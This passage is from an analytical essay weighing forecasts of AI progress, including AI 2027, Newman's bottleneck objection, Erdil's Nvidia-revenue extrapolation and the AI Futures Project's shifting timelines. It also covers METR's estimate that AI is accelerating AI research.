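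Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their estimates are rough. Another method they tried, multiplying separate guesses about each kind of gain, gave a multiplier of 417 for the same milestone. They rejected that figure because it felt too high.

### Newman's objection

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman adds up how long the forecast's research would take humans alone and points out that the forecast fits more than a century of work into about a year. He argues that this could happen only if AI sped up nearly every part of the work, because the slowest part would limit the overall pace. Besides running experiments, the work includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking that models are safe.

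He later conceded that this objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding, but the size of the effect is still worth calculating. The table shows roughly how many years each step would take if some slow activity capped the multiplier at a given level. Where the cap makes no difference, the table uses the forecast's medians.

| Highest possible multiplier | Coder to researcher | Researcher to superintelligent researcher | Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | Total |
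|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 19 | about 24 years |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.8 | about 5 years |
| 250 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 1 year |
| No limit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | about 10 months |

A limit of 250 would barely change the forecast, so showing that 2,000 is unrealistic does little to undermine it. A limit of 25 would stretch a one-year takeoff to five years, and a single activity could impose that limit if it makes up 4% of the work now and never gets faster. Even then, progress would probably be faster than the table suggests, because the company would keep buying chips and the forecast assumes it won't.

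Newman also suspects that the forecast underestimates how long complicated projects take. One of its authors called the concern reasonable, since their method resembles planning and planners tend to be too optimistic.

### Erdil's dates and Nvidia's revenue

Erdil gives about a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work by 2035. He extrapolates revenue to get his dates because no benchmark measures the ability to do every remote job. His threshold is the $20 trillion a year that remote workers earn. He prefers to track Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes it every quarter and sells chips to most of the industry.

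Erdil considers three ways revenue could grow. If it kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, around 2033. But since early 2023, annualised revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries. Erdil thinks growth will fall between these two cases, with the growth rate dropping by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

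He uses the internet as his precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom crash, growth became about ten times slower, and inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Nvidia's revenue has since grown much faster than the straight line. Fortune reported in August 2026 that revenue for the quarter ending in July was $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier. Annualised revenue therefore rose from about $187 billion to $385 billion, an average increase of about $50 billion a quarter. The straight line's $20 billion a quarter would have taken it to $267 billion. Doubling would have taken it to $374 billion, slightly less than the actual figure.

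This is good evidence against the straight-line forecast, which Erdil had already called too pessimistic. It doesn't rule out his middle forecast, which also starts steeply and flattens later. Growth may already be slowing slightly. HotHardware reported that Nvidia expected revenue of $108 billion in the following quarter, up 12%, while doubling in a year requires growth of about 19% a quarter. If annualized revenue kept growing by $50 billion each quarter, it would take almost a century to reach $20 trillion.

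Nvidia's revenue also reflects what other companies spend on AI chips rather than what they earn from AI. They could be buying too many chips, as telecoms companies laid too much cable during the dotcom boom. AI companies' revenue is more direct evidence, and it has grown even faster. If press reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown roughly fourfold since the end of 2025. Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. So far it has grown faster than that, but more than six of the eight years remain.

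The threshold is questionable too. If AI did remote work for a tenth of what people charge, it could do all of it for $2 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue doubled every year from July 2026, it would pass $2 trillion at the end of 2028 and $20 trillion in the spring of 2032. We can't infer from these figures how fast AI workers will be, since customers could be paying for a few very fast copies or many slow ones.

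### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

*AI 2027* depicts faster AI progress than its main authors expected by the time it came out. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Lifland gave about a 20% chance that events would move at least as fast as in the scenario.

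| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

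The delay in December 2025 is larger than it looks, because the Automated Coder is an easier milestone. The forecast moved later mainly because the old model exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The model did not account for software getting harder to improve, and a bug made the early speed-ups too large. Fixing these problems added about two years. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added another year, and so did allowing for the compute that experiments need.

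The December model also predicted a slower takeoff. It gave a 38% chance of one as fast as the median in *AI 2027*.

The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple way to predict the date from *coding uplift*, the number of times faster programmers work with AI. They assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

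months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Estimates of current uplift vary widely. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4. An uplift of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027. The formula is therefore less sensitive to current uplift than the range of estimates might suggest, but it depends entirely on the gain continuing to double.

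### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The AI Futures Project has also graded its scenario and found that overall progress was about 65% of what *AI 2027* had predicted, according to Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts. AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction, but AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17%. Newman objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in real work. In August 2026, Lifland and his coauthors estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

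The measure with the worst grade, how much AI speeds up AI progress, then moved furthest ahead of the forecast. In a report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

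The forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Simple extrapolations put the AI researcher's arrival between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors.

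The figure of 1.7 depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. It is roughly what one gets by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). By the same calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. The low end would be only a modest surprise, since Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

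Zvi also reports that the acceleration is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. METR saw no clear bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to Erdil's argument about experiments and data.

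Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents contrary evidence from OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict. Naam says little about Anthropic because it hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

METR and Naam could both be right. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on the combined benchmark score behind METR's estimate, while AI still struggles with the long, messy assignments that Naam describes. In that case, the acceleration would be real but might fade when it reached the parts of research that benchmarks miss. Zvi takes a middle position in Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*|

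, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Forecasters have generally been too cautious about AI progress lately. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. That record doesn't settle whether Amodei's forecast is right, since it is much more ambitious than a forecast of a benchmark score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's version of it probably won't come true.

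### An early date doesn't mean fast workers

Most of this evidence is about when AI will be able to do the work, not how fast or efficient it will be at that point. The AI Futures Project's definition of AI that can automate white-collar work separates these questions. The AI must be able to do 95% of America's remote jobs, but it only has to do any tenth of them at a time, using half of the country's AI compute.

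About 61 million Americans have jobs that can be done from home, and a tenth of that is about six million. If America had 70% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, half of its share would be four to six million. That would give the AI 0.7 to 0.9 of a chip for each job, which is almost exactly Erdil's estimate for a brain. The AI could therefore arrive in 2027, 18 years earlier than he forecasts, without being more efficient than he expects.

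In the AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when AI reaches human level sooner, but Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He suspects that if AI took decades to get there, takeoff might be extremely fast, because the world would have an enormous stock of chips by then. The first methods to work would probably also waste a lot of compute, leaving plenty of room for quick improvements.

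Erdil himself projects that the world will have about 100 billion H100-equivalents in 2045. A company with 1% of them could run a billion AI researchers at human speed, even if each needed a whole chip. The AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments, but the company would also have far more chips for experiments than any company has today.

The best measurements of speed so far don't clearly favour either side. Agents were about 8.5 times as fast as people on work they completed successfully, not counting the time to check it. That is much faster than "not much faster than humans" suggests, but less than a third of the speed *AI 2027* requires of its superhuman coder. The measurements also compared agents with ordinary professionals, while *AI 2027* uses a leading company's best programmer as its baseline.
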